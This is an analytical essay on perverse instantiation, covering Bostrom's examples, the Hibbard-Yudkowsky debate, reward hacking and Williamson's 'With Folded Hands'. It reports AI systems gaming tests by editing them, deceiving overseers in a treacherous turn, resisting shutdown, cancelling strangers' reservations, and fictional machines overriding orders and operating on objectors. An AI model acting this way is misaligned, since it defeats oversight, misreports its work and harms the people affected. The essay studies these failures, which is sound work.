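# Perverse instantiation and the confinement of human activity

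## What perverse instantiation means

Perverse instantiation is a failure in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system satisfies the goal people gave it, but in a way they never intended and would reject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), described it as a superintelligence achieving its final goal in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers" who defined that goal. Here, a superintelligence is a machine that surpasses humans in general intelligence, and a final goal is one it pursues for its own sake. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins.

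The idea of perverse instantiation depends on a difference between the stated value, which is the goal or measure the AI receives, and the intended value, which is what the people who set the goal wanted from it. The two usually go together. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, the security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan cite press reports of an AI agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. The stated value was a place in the class. The user presumably wanted to get it by the means gyms ordinarily allow, such as a waiting list, but never thought to say so. Few people would spell that out to a human assistant either. Schneier and Raghavan have proposed measuring this gap with a "genie coefficient", which would record how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant.

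Bostrom grants that a clever enough machine might know what people meant. But he argues that its final goal is whatever the code represents, so the programmers' meaning matters to it only as a means, for instance as something to feign respect for until nobody can switch it off. He also does not think that a machine conscience is an easy way out, because an AI whose goal is to avoid pangs of guilt can reach it by removing the part of itself that produces guilt. A commentary on Bostrom's chapter from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) links this to what other researchers call the "literalness problem". People share a background understanding of a phrase like "make us happy", and the goal does not include that background unless somebody puts it there. The commentary also mentions Richard Loosemore's objection that the argument assumes one particular style of AI. This is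 a reasonable objection, because Bostrom's answer works for a machine whose goal stays fixed while its understanding of people improves, but is much weaker for a machine whose goal is to do what people mean.

The word "intentions" raises another difficulty. People use AI largely to find solutions they have not thought of, and nobody can intend a particular solution before knowing what it is. Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, illustrates this with the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move astonished everyone, including its programmers; the program estimated that a human would play it one time in 10,000. If every unforeseen method violates an intention, then move 37 was a perverse instantiation, which is absurd. Wolf-Brenner suspects that "unintended" has been confused with "unanticipated" and leaves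 the problem for others to solve.

A workable repair is to ask whether the people who set the goal would reject the result once they understood it. AlphaGo's programmers had no reason to reject move 37. In another of Wolf-Brenner's cases, someone asks for a sandwich, gets ham and cheese, and would reject it because they are a vegetarian. Wolf-Brenner doubts that this violates any intention, since the sandwich-maker knew only half of what the other person expected. He is right that the sandwich-maker deserves no blame, but the request still left out a requirement, and perverse instantiation concerns such omissions. The repair works only if the AI has not changed the preferences of the people judging the result.

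### Malignant failure without extinction

Bostrom lists perverse instantiation as one of three "malignant failure modes". Another is infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment that serves its goal, preventing humanity from realising what it values. The third is mind crime, in which an AI creates minds with moral status inside its own computations, such as conscious simulations of people, and mistreats or destroys them.

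Perverse instantiation differs from infrastructure profusion in where the harm arises. Bostrom imagines a factory AI that makes paperclips without limit. Harm from the factories is infrastructure profusion, while harm from the excess of paperclips is perverse instantiation. By the same reasoning, if people lose their freedom because an AI has built over their cities, that is infrastructure profusion, but if the AI locks them up to keep them safe, the confinement is a perverse instantiation of the safety goal.

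A living but confined humanity could count as a malignant failure under Bostrom's definition. He calls a failure malignant when it involves an existential catastrophe, which he describes as "a future that is mostly void of whatever we have reason to value". Earlier in the same chapter, he defines an existential risk as one that threatens either extinction or some other permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development. Bostrom (2009) already included both possibilities. *Malignant AI failure mode*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, also uses the term "existential catastrophe". *Superintelligence 12*, a post written for a reading group on the book, instead defines a malignant failure as one that involves human extinction, which would exclude a humanity that is confined but alive.

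The shortcut is understandable, because most of the literature is about extinction. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, observe that Bostrom's book, too, is mainly about extinction. They also describe "value extinction", in which some form of humanity survives but an AI controls the future according to values that everyone now alive would consider worthless. A population that is healthy, fed and permanently shut indoors could fit that description.

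*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, points out that worldwide mass suffering, however terrible, is not an existential risk in Bostrom's sense if humanity could endure and outlast it, because his definition requires permanent harm. Ten years of global confinement followed by release would therefore not qualify, and neither would the lifelong confinement of a single town. Bostrom adds that a malignant failure removes any chance to try again, so it can happen at most once. The gym booking has the structure of a perverse instantiation but is not malignant. Even calling it a perverse instantiation stretches his definition, since the agent was not a superintelligence and its goal came from a user, not a programmer.

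### Midas, genies and indifference

The idea is much older than computers. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his bread, wine and daughter all turned to gold. Schneier and Raghavan stress that the gods gave him what he asked for without cheating him, and that he could not list in advance every exception he needed. They also cite Tithonus, who received immortality without youth and withered, and the golem of Prague, which protected its community so ceaselessly that someone had to stop it. In his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom uses Midas to show what happens when people give a powerful optimisation process a badly specified goal. *Superintelligence 12* dates the idea's first application to AI to 1947 at the latest, in *With Folded Hands*, a story about machines that guard people from harm.

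A genie's motives make it a misleading model for perverse instantiation. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, a reader pointed out that the genie of fiction looks for ways to trick the wisher, to prove a point about rash wishes, while an AI of Bostrom's kind acts only to achieve its goal and damages people's unstated goals as a side effect. The IEET commentary describes the outcome as perverse only to us. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, gives the example of a household robot that is asked for a high-protein dinner when there is no meat in the house. It cooks the cat because it doesn't understand that the family values the cat more as a pet than as food. Yampolskiy (2015) concludes more generally that indifference to human values, including human survival, could be enough to make a powerful AI an existential threat.

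Harm from an indifferent optimiser is easier to predict than harm from a malicious genie, which would turn any wording against the wisher in ways nobody could guess. The optimiser does damage where something people care about stands in the way of its goal and is not included in that goal. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) summarises the problem as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want" and explains it mathematically. When a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them.

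A toy calculation shows why the extremes appear. Suppose a person spends *h* hours a day outdoors, each hour outdoors carries a small expected number of accidents *p*, and staying indoors is perfectly safe. Expected accidents per day are then *p* × *h*. An AI that minimises only this number chooses *h* = 0, whether *p* is one in ten or one in ten million. The person would still go out when the risk is tiny, because they value an hour outdoors more than avoiding that risk, but the formula leaves this value out. If it includes a value *v* for each hour outdoors and a harm *c* for each accident, the AI has to compare *v* with *p* × *c*, and it no longer keeps the person indoors when the risk is small enough.

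### Edge instantiation, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky (2016), a theorist of AI risk, built on Russell's observation. Edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to lie at an extreme edge of the space of possible solutions, where it looks to people like a very strange example of what they asked for, or no example at all. Yudkowsky classes it as a special case of perverse instantiation. One of his examples is that optimising for as much human safety as possible "will drive human freedom to zero".

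That claim is slightly too strong. It holds where every freedom reduces safety, as in the toy calculation. But a person who can leave a burning building is safer than one who cannot, so a safety-maximising AI would have a reason to preserve that ability, or at least to replace it with something that works better. It would have no reason to preserve freedoms that do not make people safer overall, and these include most of what people do with their days.

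Yudkowsky also hypothesizes that edge instantiation resists simple repairs. In his example, an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop because more water scores higher. When its makers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other agents to carry the water. They then change the goal so that four buckets earn full marks and further water earns nothing. The agent can still raise its probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by having copies of itself refill the cauldron repeatedly in case something goes wrong. After each repair, the best remaining option is another extreme. The gym booking required only a cancelled reservation, which is not extreme, so it is at most a perverse instantiation and not an edge instantiation.

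Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, means scoring highly on a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what people want) through behaviour that does not serve the intended value. Schneier and Raghavan describe a coding agent that must make software pass its tests and edits the tests so that they stop reporting failures. Bostrom describes a related failure, which he calls wireheading, in which an AI with the goal of maximising its future reward signal seizes the signal and fixes it at maximum. But perverse instantiation does not require a proxy. Bostrom allows, for the sake of argument, that programmers might manage to specify happiness itself rather than an outward sign of it, and he still describes a way for the AI to produce a result that nobody wanted.

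Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law is about measures in general, so it applies in schools and hospitals even when no computer is involved. Wolf-Brenner imagines an AI that improves children's grades by giving them the answers to the next test. Grades are some guide to learning as long as learning is the main way to raise them. Once the children have the answers, their grades rise but they learn no more than before. The terms overlap in this case, because the AI has hacked its reward, grades have stopped being a good measure of learning, as Goodhart's law predicts, and the result is a perverse instantiation of the school's goal.

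### Constrained activity

These terms all describe how an outcome differs from what people wanted, but not what people lose as a result. "Constrained activity" is a working term for one kind of loss, in which an outcome meets the stated value but sharply reduces the range of things people can do. The term is not Bostrom's, and it does not correspond to any of his three failure modes. Both parts of the definition must hold, so a safety system that locks people in and then lets them come to harm does not count, because it has failed at its task.

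Perverse instantiation and constrained activity overlap, but each can occur without the other. The AI that deletes its own sense of guilt has perversely instantiated its goal, but this need not restrict what anyone can do. A government that orders a quarantine intends people to stay at home, so an AI that enforces the order restricts them severely without violating the intentions of those who set its goal.

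"The range of things people can do" is also ambiguous, because an AI can reduce what people are permitted to do, what they are able to do, or what they want to do. Consider a woman who walks by the river every evening. A curfew takes away her permission, but she can still go and risk a fine. A locked door takes away her ability, even if no rule forbids the walk. Persuasion, a drug or long habit might take away her wish to go, even though the door is unlocked and the walk is legal.

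The first two merge when the same system sets a rule and physically enforces it. Human authorities usually leave some room for disobedience, because they cannot watch every door. Software that controls the doors can leave none, in which case people immediately become unable to do what it prohibits. The gym members who lost their reservations were in a similar position on a small scale. They still wanted to attend, and no gym rule excluded them, but the booking system no longer had places for them.

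Changes in what people want are harder to detect. Counting her options would not reveal that she has lost interest in the river, because her option set (everything she could bring about if she chose to) stays the same size. A record of her movements would look the same as that of someone locked indoors. Asking her would not settle the matter either, since she would truthfully say that she has no wish to go out.

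## An AI told to make people smile or be happy

Bostrom's best-known examples of perverse instantiation form a sequence. Programmers set a goal, an AI finds a solution that horrifies them, they amend the goal, and the AI finds another horrifying solution. The sequence begins with damage to what people can do and ends with a change in what they want.

### From smiles to electrodes

The first goal is to make people smile. According to the IEET commentary, the programmers picture an AI that tells jokes, but paralysing everyone's facial muscles is a more efficient way to get smiles. A woman whose face is paralysed in a smile can still walk, read and see her friends, but she cannot frown and would find it hard to eat or speak clearly. Strangers would also think she was happy, so she has lost one of the ordinary ways of showing that something is wrong.

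This is a serious injury, but she can still do most of her activities. Keeping the smile in place could be more restrictive, because an AI whose goal is permanent smiles has a reason to stop surgeons from reversing the paralysis and to stop anyone else from helping them.

The programmers then forbid the AI to interfere directly with facial muscles. It responds by taking control of the part of the brain that moves those muscles and stimulating it constantly. The woman's muscles now work, but she cannot control them, so she can do roughly what she could do before. The amendment ruled out one method without making a fixed smile any less valuable to the AI, so the AI found another. The new method is arguably worse for the woman, because the AI is now operating on her brain.

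When the goal is to make people happy rather than to make them smile, Bostrom's AI implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains and leaves them on. A woman with these electrodes is still physically able to frown, talk and go for a walk. She may never do so, because no walk could feel better than the stimulation already does. Almost all her options could remain open even though she uses none of them. If the pleasure is so strong that she cannot form a plan, she has lost abilities as well, but Bostrom does not say whether it is. The case resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people whatever experiences they would like.

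One response is to choose a better goal. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, consider Bostrom's examples together with two that Yampolskiy gave for the goal of making all people happy. In Yampolskiy's examples, the AI either lobotomises everyone or kills everyone, since a world without people contains no unhappy people. Psychologists have broader measures than happiness, including one that combines positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Someone who has been lobotomised or has electrodes in her pleasure centres is unlikely to have all five.

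Killing everyone also satisfies the goal "make all people flourish". So does a secret genocide that continues until the few people left, unaware of it, all flourish. Aliman and Kester attribute this to scoring only the final state of the world. They would have the AI score the whole change, including the action that causes it, by how people today react when they imagine it. Most people today dislike the idea of the electrodes, so using them would score badly even though the future recipients would be delighted.

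### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

All of this assumes that someone can express happiness or flourishing in a form a machine can use. Bostrom thinks this would be hard, as it would be for freedom or justice. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it in simpler terms, and then define those, until only mathematical operations and memory addresses remained. Alternatively, the programmer could show the machine examples of happy people and let it learn from them.

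Bill Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) proposed building machines that are motivated by human happiness. Hibbard distrusted fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because he imagined a super-intelligent machine searching them for loopholes. He wanted engineers to build relatively simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, with smiles only part of the signal. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more complex machines as an innate emotion, so that human happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard also warned of a perverse solution, in which a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people.

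Yudkowsky objected in 2003 that a euphoric drug or quintillions of microscopic mannequins would satisfy Hibbard's machine. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that this described a crude reflex and not an intelligent mind. He argued that an intelligent machine would predict the long-term effects of its actions and learn that people are happy when they have a loving family, friends, exercise, freedom and a meaningful vocation, and unhappy when they are lonely, addicted or unfree. He compared such a machine to a baby, whose love for its mother starts with warmth and milk and grows into something much richer.

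Hibbard's reply matters for constrained activity because it gives the machine a reason to protect people's freedom, but only because freedom tends to produce happy faces and voices. If the machine found a drug that produced them more reliably, it would lose that reason. Hibbard said that he delights in the sound of happiness in his wife's voice and has never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. Presumably this is because he cares about his wife as well as the sound. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a machine that starts out valuing only the sound would come to care about the wife.

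The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky asked in a draft chapter whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory, because the AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. In related correspondence, he added that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognises human happiness more accurately than people do.

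Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, answered that telling two things apart is different from knowing which of them counts. He illustrated this with a story he admits may not be true. Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network then sorts another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it does no better than chance. It had learned to recognise the weather, because the tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones.

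Smiles present the same difficulty. Suppose programmers train a machine on images of human smiles, marked as positive, and of frowns, cats and a boat, marked as negative. A rule that counts molecular smileys as smiles fits these examples perfectly, and so does a rule that excludes them. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible rules for dividing them into smiles and everything else. Many of these rules fit the examples, so the one the machine learns depends on how it generalises.

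This answers the charge of contradiction, but the count doesn't show that a machine will generalise badly, because it applies equally to every image classifier, including the ones that work. Yudkowsky's stronger point is that a perfect definition of a smile would not help. A machine that recognised smiles exactly as Hibbard does would behave well while it was weak, because pleasing its programmers would be its only way to get smiles. Once it was powerful enough, it would wire their faces into permanent smiles and make copies. It could do this without mistaking one thing for another, and the outcome is much the same as Bostrom's facial paralysis.

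Hibbard changed his proposal more than once. Yudkowsky records a version from 2004 in which people's expressions of agreement would train the machine to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognised would then train its actions. This version has the same problem, because a powerful machine could also manufacture the expressions of agreement. In June 2006 a correspondent objected that the machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied that drug-induced ecstasy is not the only form of happiness, and pointed to psychologists' distinction between hedonic happiness (pleasure) and eudaimonic happiness (closer to living well).

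In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) eventually conceded that his 2001 proposal might lead an AI to alter people so that they express more happiness, and he connected this with Bostrom's perverse instantiation. His new design uses two machines. One only observes people and builds a model of them. The other acts in the world and uses the model to find out how much people would value a possible future, on a scale from 0 to 1.

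It matters which version of a person the acting machine consults. Write *u*(*t*, *L*) for the value that someone with the preferences she holds at time *t* gives to a life *L*. If the machine maximises *u*(future, *L*), it can raise the score by changing her preferences, and a woman with electrodes in her brain might rate her life at 1. Hibbard replaces this with *u*(now, *L*). The machine shows a simulated future to a model of the woman as she is today, which might rate the same life at 0.05, so altering her later would not raise the score. This puts in mathematical form the question of whether people would reject a result once they understood it, and it addresses the problem that the AI might have changed the people who judge.

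Hibbard also prevents the AI from raising average happiness by getting rid of unhappy people. If nine people rate their lives at 0.8 and a tenth rates hers at 0.1, the average is 0.73. If the tenth dies and drops out of the calculation, the average rises to 0.8. Hibbard instead keeps her in the calculation with a value of zero, so the average falls to 0.72.

Hibbard thinks people would regard it as a catastrophe if a machine ran the world forever on the values of a single year, so in his design the machine must relearn people's values from time to time. The drawback is that each update will include any influence the machine has had on those values since the last one. The machine has no incentive to change people's values to raise its present score, but it could still change them as a side effect of something else, and the next version of its goal would be defined by the changed values.

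### The argument in four premises

The smile, the electrodes and the mannequins all depend on one argument:

1. Some ways of satisfying the stated goal are ones that the people who set it would reject.
2. Those people fail to foresee some of these solutions, and so do not rule them out.
3. A capable enough optimiser finds a solution of this kind that scores higher than the intended one, and is able to carry it out.
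4. The optimiser has no reason to prefer the intended solution.

It follows that the optimiser carries out a solution that people would reject.

Russell's observation about variables missing from an objective supports the claim that goals admit unwanted solutions, as does a later theorem about values that a goal omits. Bostrom himself foresaw the paralysis and the electrodes, but according to the IEET commentary, he defends the claim about foresight by saying that these are a tiny sample of the unwanted solutions and that people may be unable to think of some of the others. People have filters that stop them from considering bizarre methods, and an AI may lack those filters. As with Yudkowsky's cauldron, ruling out one bad solution gives little protection against others.

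The claim about capability is more open to dispute. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Davis (2014) doubts that great intelligence brings anything like unlimited power. He points out that making a machine ten times faster only lets it do in an hour what the slower one does in ten. Bostrom uses the gap between a human and a mouse as his comparison, and Davis asks what follows if the right comparison is between an elephant and a mouse. In that case, an AI could think of the electrodes but have no way to install them in eight billion people who object.

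Bostrom can use the orthogonality thesis to defend the claim that the optimiser has no reason to prefer what people intended. This thesis is that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (Bostrom, 2012). If he is right, becoming more intelligent does not by itself make a smile-maximiser care about happiness. But the thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely engineers are to produce an AI that understands them perfectly and is indifferent to what they meant.

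### Would an intelligent AI know what people meant?

Critics of Bostrom have focused on this last point. Davis notes that Bostrom credits a superintelligence with great skill at manipulating people. A good manipulator must understand what people consider moral, since someone who seems completely amoral persuades nobody. Davis finds it hard to see what technical difficulty would remain in getting an AI that understands human morality to follow it.

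Davis also proposes that the programmers choose some admirable people who have died and tell the AI to do nothing that those people would have seriously disapproved of. They must be dead so that the AI cannot manipulate them; Hibbard also puts the judges beyond the machine's reach. The rule would exclude paralysing faces and implanting electrodes without consent, but it protects freedom less dependably. Davis expects it to prevent enslavement, and says that he would feel safer with an AI guided even by the morality of 1700 than with one that worked out morality for itself. However, many admired people in 1700 accepted slavery, so the protection would depend heavily on whom the programmers chose.

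In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip: Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore calls the whole class of such scenarios logically incoherent. One example, which he quotes from the psychologist Gary Marcus, is a computer that sets out to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore argues that a machine so confused about the meaning of "pleasure" would be confused about much else, and would never become powerful. He expects that such a machine would notice its fault.

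In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) begins by observing that goals are vague. Even "maximise paperclips" does not settle whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper. Programmers cannot answer every such question in advance, so the AI must learn what its final goal is. This seems impossible, because the AI needs a standard for judging whether it has the right goal, and that standard then seems to have been its real goal all along. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, meaning how well the AI's possible goals fit with one another and with its beliefs about the world. He argues that an AI that reasons about its goals in this way is open to ethical reasons.

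Petersen acknowledges the objection that a tyrant who wants as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent. He responds with a philosophical example about a woman who doesn't mind pain as long as it will fall on a future Tuesday. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic, knowing that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent must be able to cooperate with its future selves. But a smile-maximiser passes that test easily, because its goal is the same on Tuesday as it was on Monday. Petersen is more persuasive about vagueness. An AI told to make people smile must decide whether a paralysed face counts as smiling, and the obvious evidence is how people use the word.

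Bostrom replies to all such objections that an AI can know what people meant and still not care. This is coherent. An accountant may know what legislators wanted from a tax relief and still use a loophole in it. Studying the law further would not make her stop, because she has not misunderstood it. So Loosemore is wrong if he means that such a machine must be confused.

The reply is less effective against Davis, who asks why engineers could not use the AI's understanding to set its goal. Bostrom's defenders say the understanding would come too late, because people have to give a machine its goal while it is still too simple to understand them, and by the time it does understand, it has no motive to change the goal. Their answer depends on the goal being set before the machine understands people.

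### The treacherous turn

An AI that knows what people want but doesn't care has a reason to hide its indifference. Bostrom calls the result a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then acts directly on its own goal once it is strong enough. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his book, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being charming and earning money. The sponsor becomes more satisfied as the AI becomes more capable. Then the AI works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably.

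The AI in this story need not be deceitful. It may have pleased the sponsor for years without any other plan, because it knew no better method. But if it thinks of the electrodes before it has the power to use them, it has a motive to hide the idea. Bostrom even imagines an AI that deliberately malfunctions in a reassuring way and lets its makers shut it down, so that they will trust a successor with a similar goal more.

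The makers may draw the wrong lesson from experience. Early driverless lorries crash, and better software makes them crash less, so people infer that smarter machines are safer. Bostrom accepts that this may be true up to some level of ability, but argues that beyond that level smarter machines could be more dangerous. Good results in a closed test environment would offer little reassurance, because an AI planning to turn on its makers later would produce them too.

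The IEET commentary says that this way of thinking carries significant "epistemic costs". If safe and dangerous machines behave alike until it is too late, good behaviour is no evidence of safety. That is a reason to look for other evidence, such as what happens inside the machine, but it does not make the turn more probable. Anyone who expects one needs an independent reason to think the machine's goal is wrong.

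### Language models and the scorer

A current language model asked for ways to make people smile will suggest jokes. Developers first train such models on a vast amount of human writing and only later train them to behave as instructed. Bostrom's defenders rely on the reverse order, in which an AI's goals are set before it understands what people mean. Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that training on human writing gives a model some grasp of ideas like helpfulness and honesty before its motives are settled. He thinks this makes human ideas more likely to shape those motives, though he accepts that a model could understand the ideas without being motivated by them. He is also encouraged that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over, imperfectly, to unfamiliar situations.

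Yet some capable models still score well by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours, if runs with cheating counted as failures, to more than 270 hours, if they counted as successes. METR does not consider these figures robust, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

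*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates the task from the scorer more cleanly. It changed the tests for programming problems to contradict the written instructions. No program that followed the instructions could pass, so every pass meant that the model had followed the tests instead. On one set of problems, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time. Some models rewrote the tests, while others used subtler tricks. The wording of the prompt affected how often models cheated, which suggests that they cheated partly because they were unsure what the user wanted, and that clearer instructions can reduce cheating.

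These results count against the idea that understanding people is enough, but they are only weak evidence for Bostrom's larger story. The cheating models were trying to complete their immediate task by the available measure, and the results can be explained without a hidden long-term plan. Carlsmith reads the wider record of misbehaviour similarly. He says models have deceived people and resisted shutdown, but mostly for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task. He has yet to see a worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal, though he adds that this could change fast.

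Carlsmith mainly disagrees with the assumption that a safe AI must have the right long-term goal. He accepts that a superintelligence pursuing a slightly wrong goal as hard as possible would produce a world that people consider almost worthless, and his answer is to avoid building such a machine. He thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions safely, which depends mostly on the AI's motives about its own actions. Such an AI would refuse to operate on people's brains, however many smiles the operation would produce, because it rejects that kind of action. It would therefore have a reason, independent of the score, to prefer the intended solution.

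He argues that this approach tolerates more error. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, especially on pictures designed to fool them, but are still reliable enough for many uses. Similarly, an AI's motives could be rather strange as long as it refuses the dangerous options it actually meets. An AI that optimises the whole future has no such margin for error, because it will seek out the outcomes that its goal wrongly rates highly.

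Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI might only pretend to have these motives, and that its refusals might fail in the first situation where they matter. If it also has long-term goals, it might look for the nearest strategy that its refusals do not cover, as Bostrom's AI did when it moved from the facial muscles to the brain. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on the refusals of machines that are smarter than people and have alien motives, and he wants any period of relying on them to be short.

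His proposal is therefore most convincing for AI of intermediate ability, and for catastrophic actions that an AI can recognise as forbidden. But many restrictions on people are neither catastrophic nor obviously forbidden. For example, an AI that would never seize power might still cancel a stranger's reservation for a gym class if its user asked only for a place in it.

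## Machines told to guard people from harm

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947), restrictions of this kind accumulate until people have almost nothing left to do. Underhill sells clumsy household robots in the town of Two Rivers. A new shop opens there, offering humanoids, small, graceful machines that share one central brain on a distant planet. Their only instruction, the Prime Directive, is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". Underhill's lodger, an old scientist called Sledge, built them after his own discovery led to a war that ruined his planet. He wanted machines that nobody could use for war or crime.

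The Prime Directive is the stated value. Sledge intended it to end war, crime, poverty and the pain that people cause by their mistakes. He never meant the humanoids to apply it so thoroughly, and he tries to change it when he sees the result. The outcome is a perverse instantiation because Sledge, who set the goal, rejects it. It is also a clear case of constrained activity. The humanoids plan to bring their service to every human planet. If they succeeded and nobody could ever undo it, the failure would also be malignant in Bostrom's sense.

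### What the humanoids forbid

The service begins with a free trial. A humanoid cleans Underhill's house, cooks, gives his daughter her music lesson and does his wife's hair, and his wife is delighted. When Underhill drives through a red light, a humanoid stops him and explains that driving is too dangerous for people and that every car will eventually have a humanoid driver. Other humanoids rebuild his house with sliding doors that only they can operate. He asks for doorknobs so he can get into the bathroom by himself, and the humanoid answers that people have no need to open doors.

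*Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006) lists several other bans that affect Underhill's wife. She may not cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces. She may not drive in the country, because human drivers sometimes have accidents. She may not even read novels, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations.

In an extract published by Barnes & Noble, Sledge describes touring his own planet to see how people lived under the humanoids. The humanoids had ruled out most active sports as too dangerous. They had forbidden science because laboratories can produce dangerous things, and scholarship had become pointless because the humanoids could answer any question. They rationed alcohol, disapproved of nicotine, banned drugs and supervised sex. Suicide contradicted the directive, so they kept everything lethal out of reach. People could still play cards, take up a hobby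 or walk in the park, with humanoids always watching.

The humanoids give two kinds of reason for these restrictions, and they are not equally convincing. They consider driving, sport and laboratory work dangerous, and opening doors, running a business and studying unnecessary, since a humanoid can do them better. Sledge thinks the second reason breaks people's spirit, because nothing seems worth doing once a machine is better at everything from chess to archaeology. He probably exaggerates, since people still play chess even though computers have beaten the best human players for decades. People can still do things that machines do better, unless something physically prevents them, such as a door without a handle.

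The humanoids do almost all of this without violence. They ask people to sign over their property in return for lifelong service, and most people agree. When Underhill refuses, the humanoids give away goods that compete with his, the bank where they now work calls in his loans, and a court whose judges have humanoid assistants orders his eviction. Stoddard compares this legal takeover to the classical socialist programme and reads the story as a conservative's warning about a state that regulates people for their own good. On that reading, the humanoids are so polite because they resemble officials who have a lawful reason for everything they do.

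### What happens to people who object

Sledge learns that people hate his machines only when a man crosses burning lava fields to reach his office and shoots at him. The humanoids overpower the man and take him to an operating room. Afterwards he grins, remembers his name and recognises Sledge, but does not remember trying to kill him. He whispers that he likes the humanoids because they exist to make men happy. They tell Sledge that many others have needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis to be happy under the Prime Directive.

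Before the operation, the man was no longer allowed to do most things and could no longer do many of them, but he still wanted to. The surgeons removed that desire. This also removed a piece of evidence against the humanoids, because a visitor who asked him about them would now hear only praise.

Sledge then tries to rewrite the directive so that people can work, play and risk their lives if they please. He fails because he had designed the central brain to protect the directive from all human tampering, including his own. The humanoids stop him before he reaches the crucial parts, put him on a ship and forbid him to return.

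Sledge's last attempt, a weapon he builds above Underhill's garage, also fails. In Writing Atlas' plot summary, *With Folded Hands*, the humanoids say a brain tumour had made Sledge believe he was their creator. Galaxy Press notes that Underhill ends the story by claiming to be "perfectly happy". By then he knows what the humanoids do to people who aren't, so his claim is no evidence of how he feels. Galaxy Press also traces the story to Williamson's own overprotected childhood.

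### How the directive leads there

Teaching notes from Aberystwyth University describe the humanoids as taking their mission literally. This is only partly true, because the mission also includes the word "obey", and Underhill repeatedly orders them to leave. They do follow some orders. The humanoid in his kitchen refuses to go because his wife accepted the trial, but says it would leave if she asked. But no order to let people drive would work once the service was complete. The bans follow from the directive only if guarding people takes priority over obeying them.

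Asimov's First Law says a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction, and his Second Law says it must obey orders unless they conflict with the First. Stoddard argues that Asimov and Williamson start from the same basic rules, yet Asimov's robots improve human life and Williamson's take it over. The difference seems to be how strictly the machines apply the rule about harm. A robot that strictly followed Asimov's First Law would also have to take away people's car keys, because driving carries a small chance of harm.

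Any risky activity is worse, by the directive's standard, than spending the same time safely, so the humanoids have a reason to ban driving, sport and kitchen knives. They also have a reason to supervise everyone, because they cannot enforce these bans on people they cannot see. Anyone who might change or destroy the humanoids threatens the protection of everybody else, so they exile Sledge and think that people who have learned his branch of physics need the most protection.

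The directive justifies brain surgery only if unhappiness is also a kind of harm. The directive does not mention happiness, but the humanoids describe their purpose as increasing people's happiness and safety, and Sledge had designed them for both. Counting unhappiness as harm could have limited the bans. If a man is miserable because he cannot climb mountains, the humanoids should weigh his misery against the chance that he falls. Surgery lets them avoid that choice by making him happy to stay off the mountain. A machine that counted unhappiness as harm but could not change what people want would have to leave them some of their dangerous pleasures.

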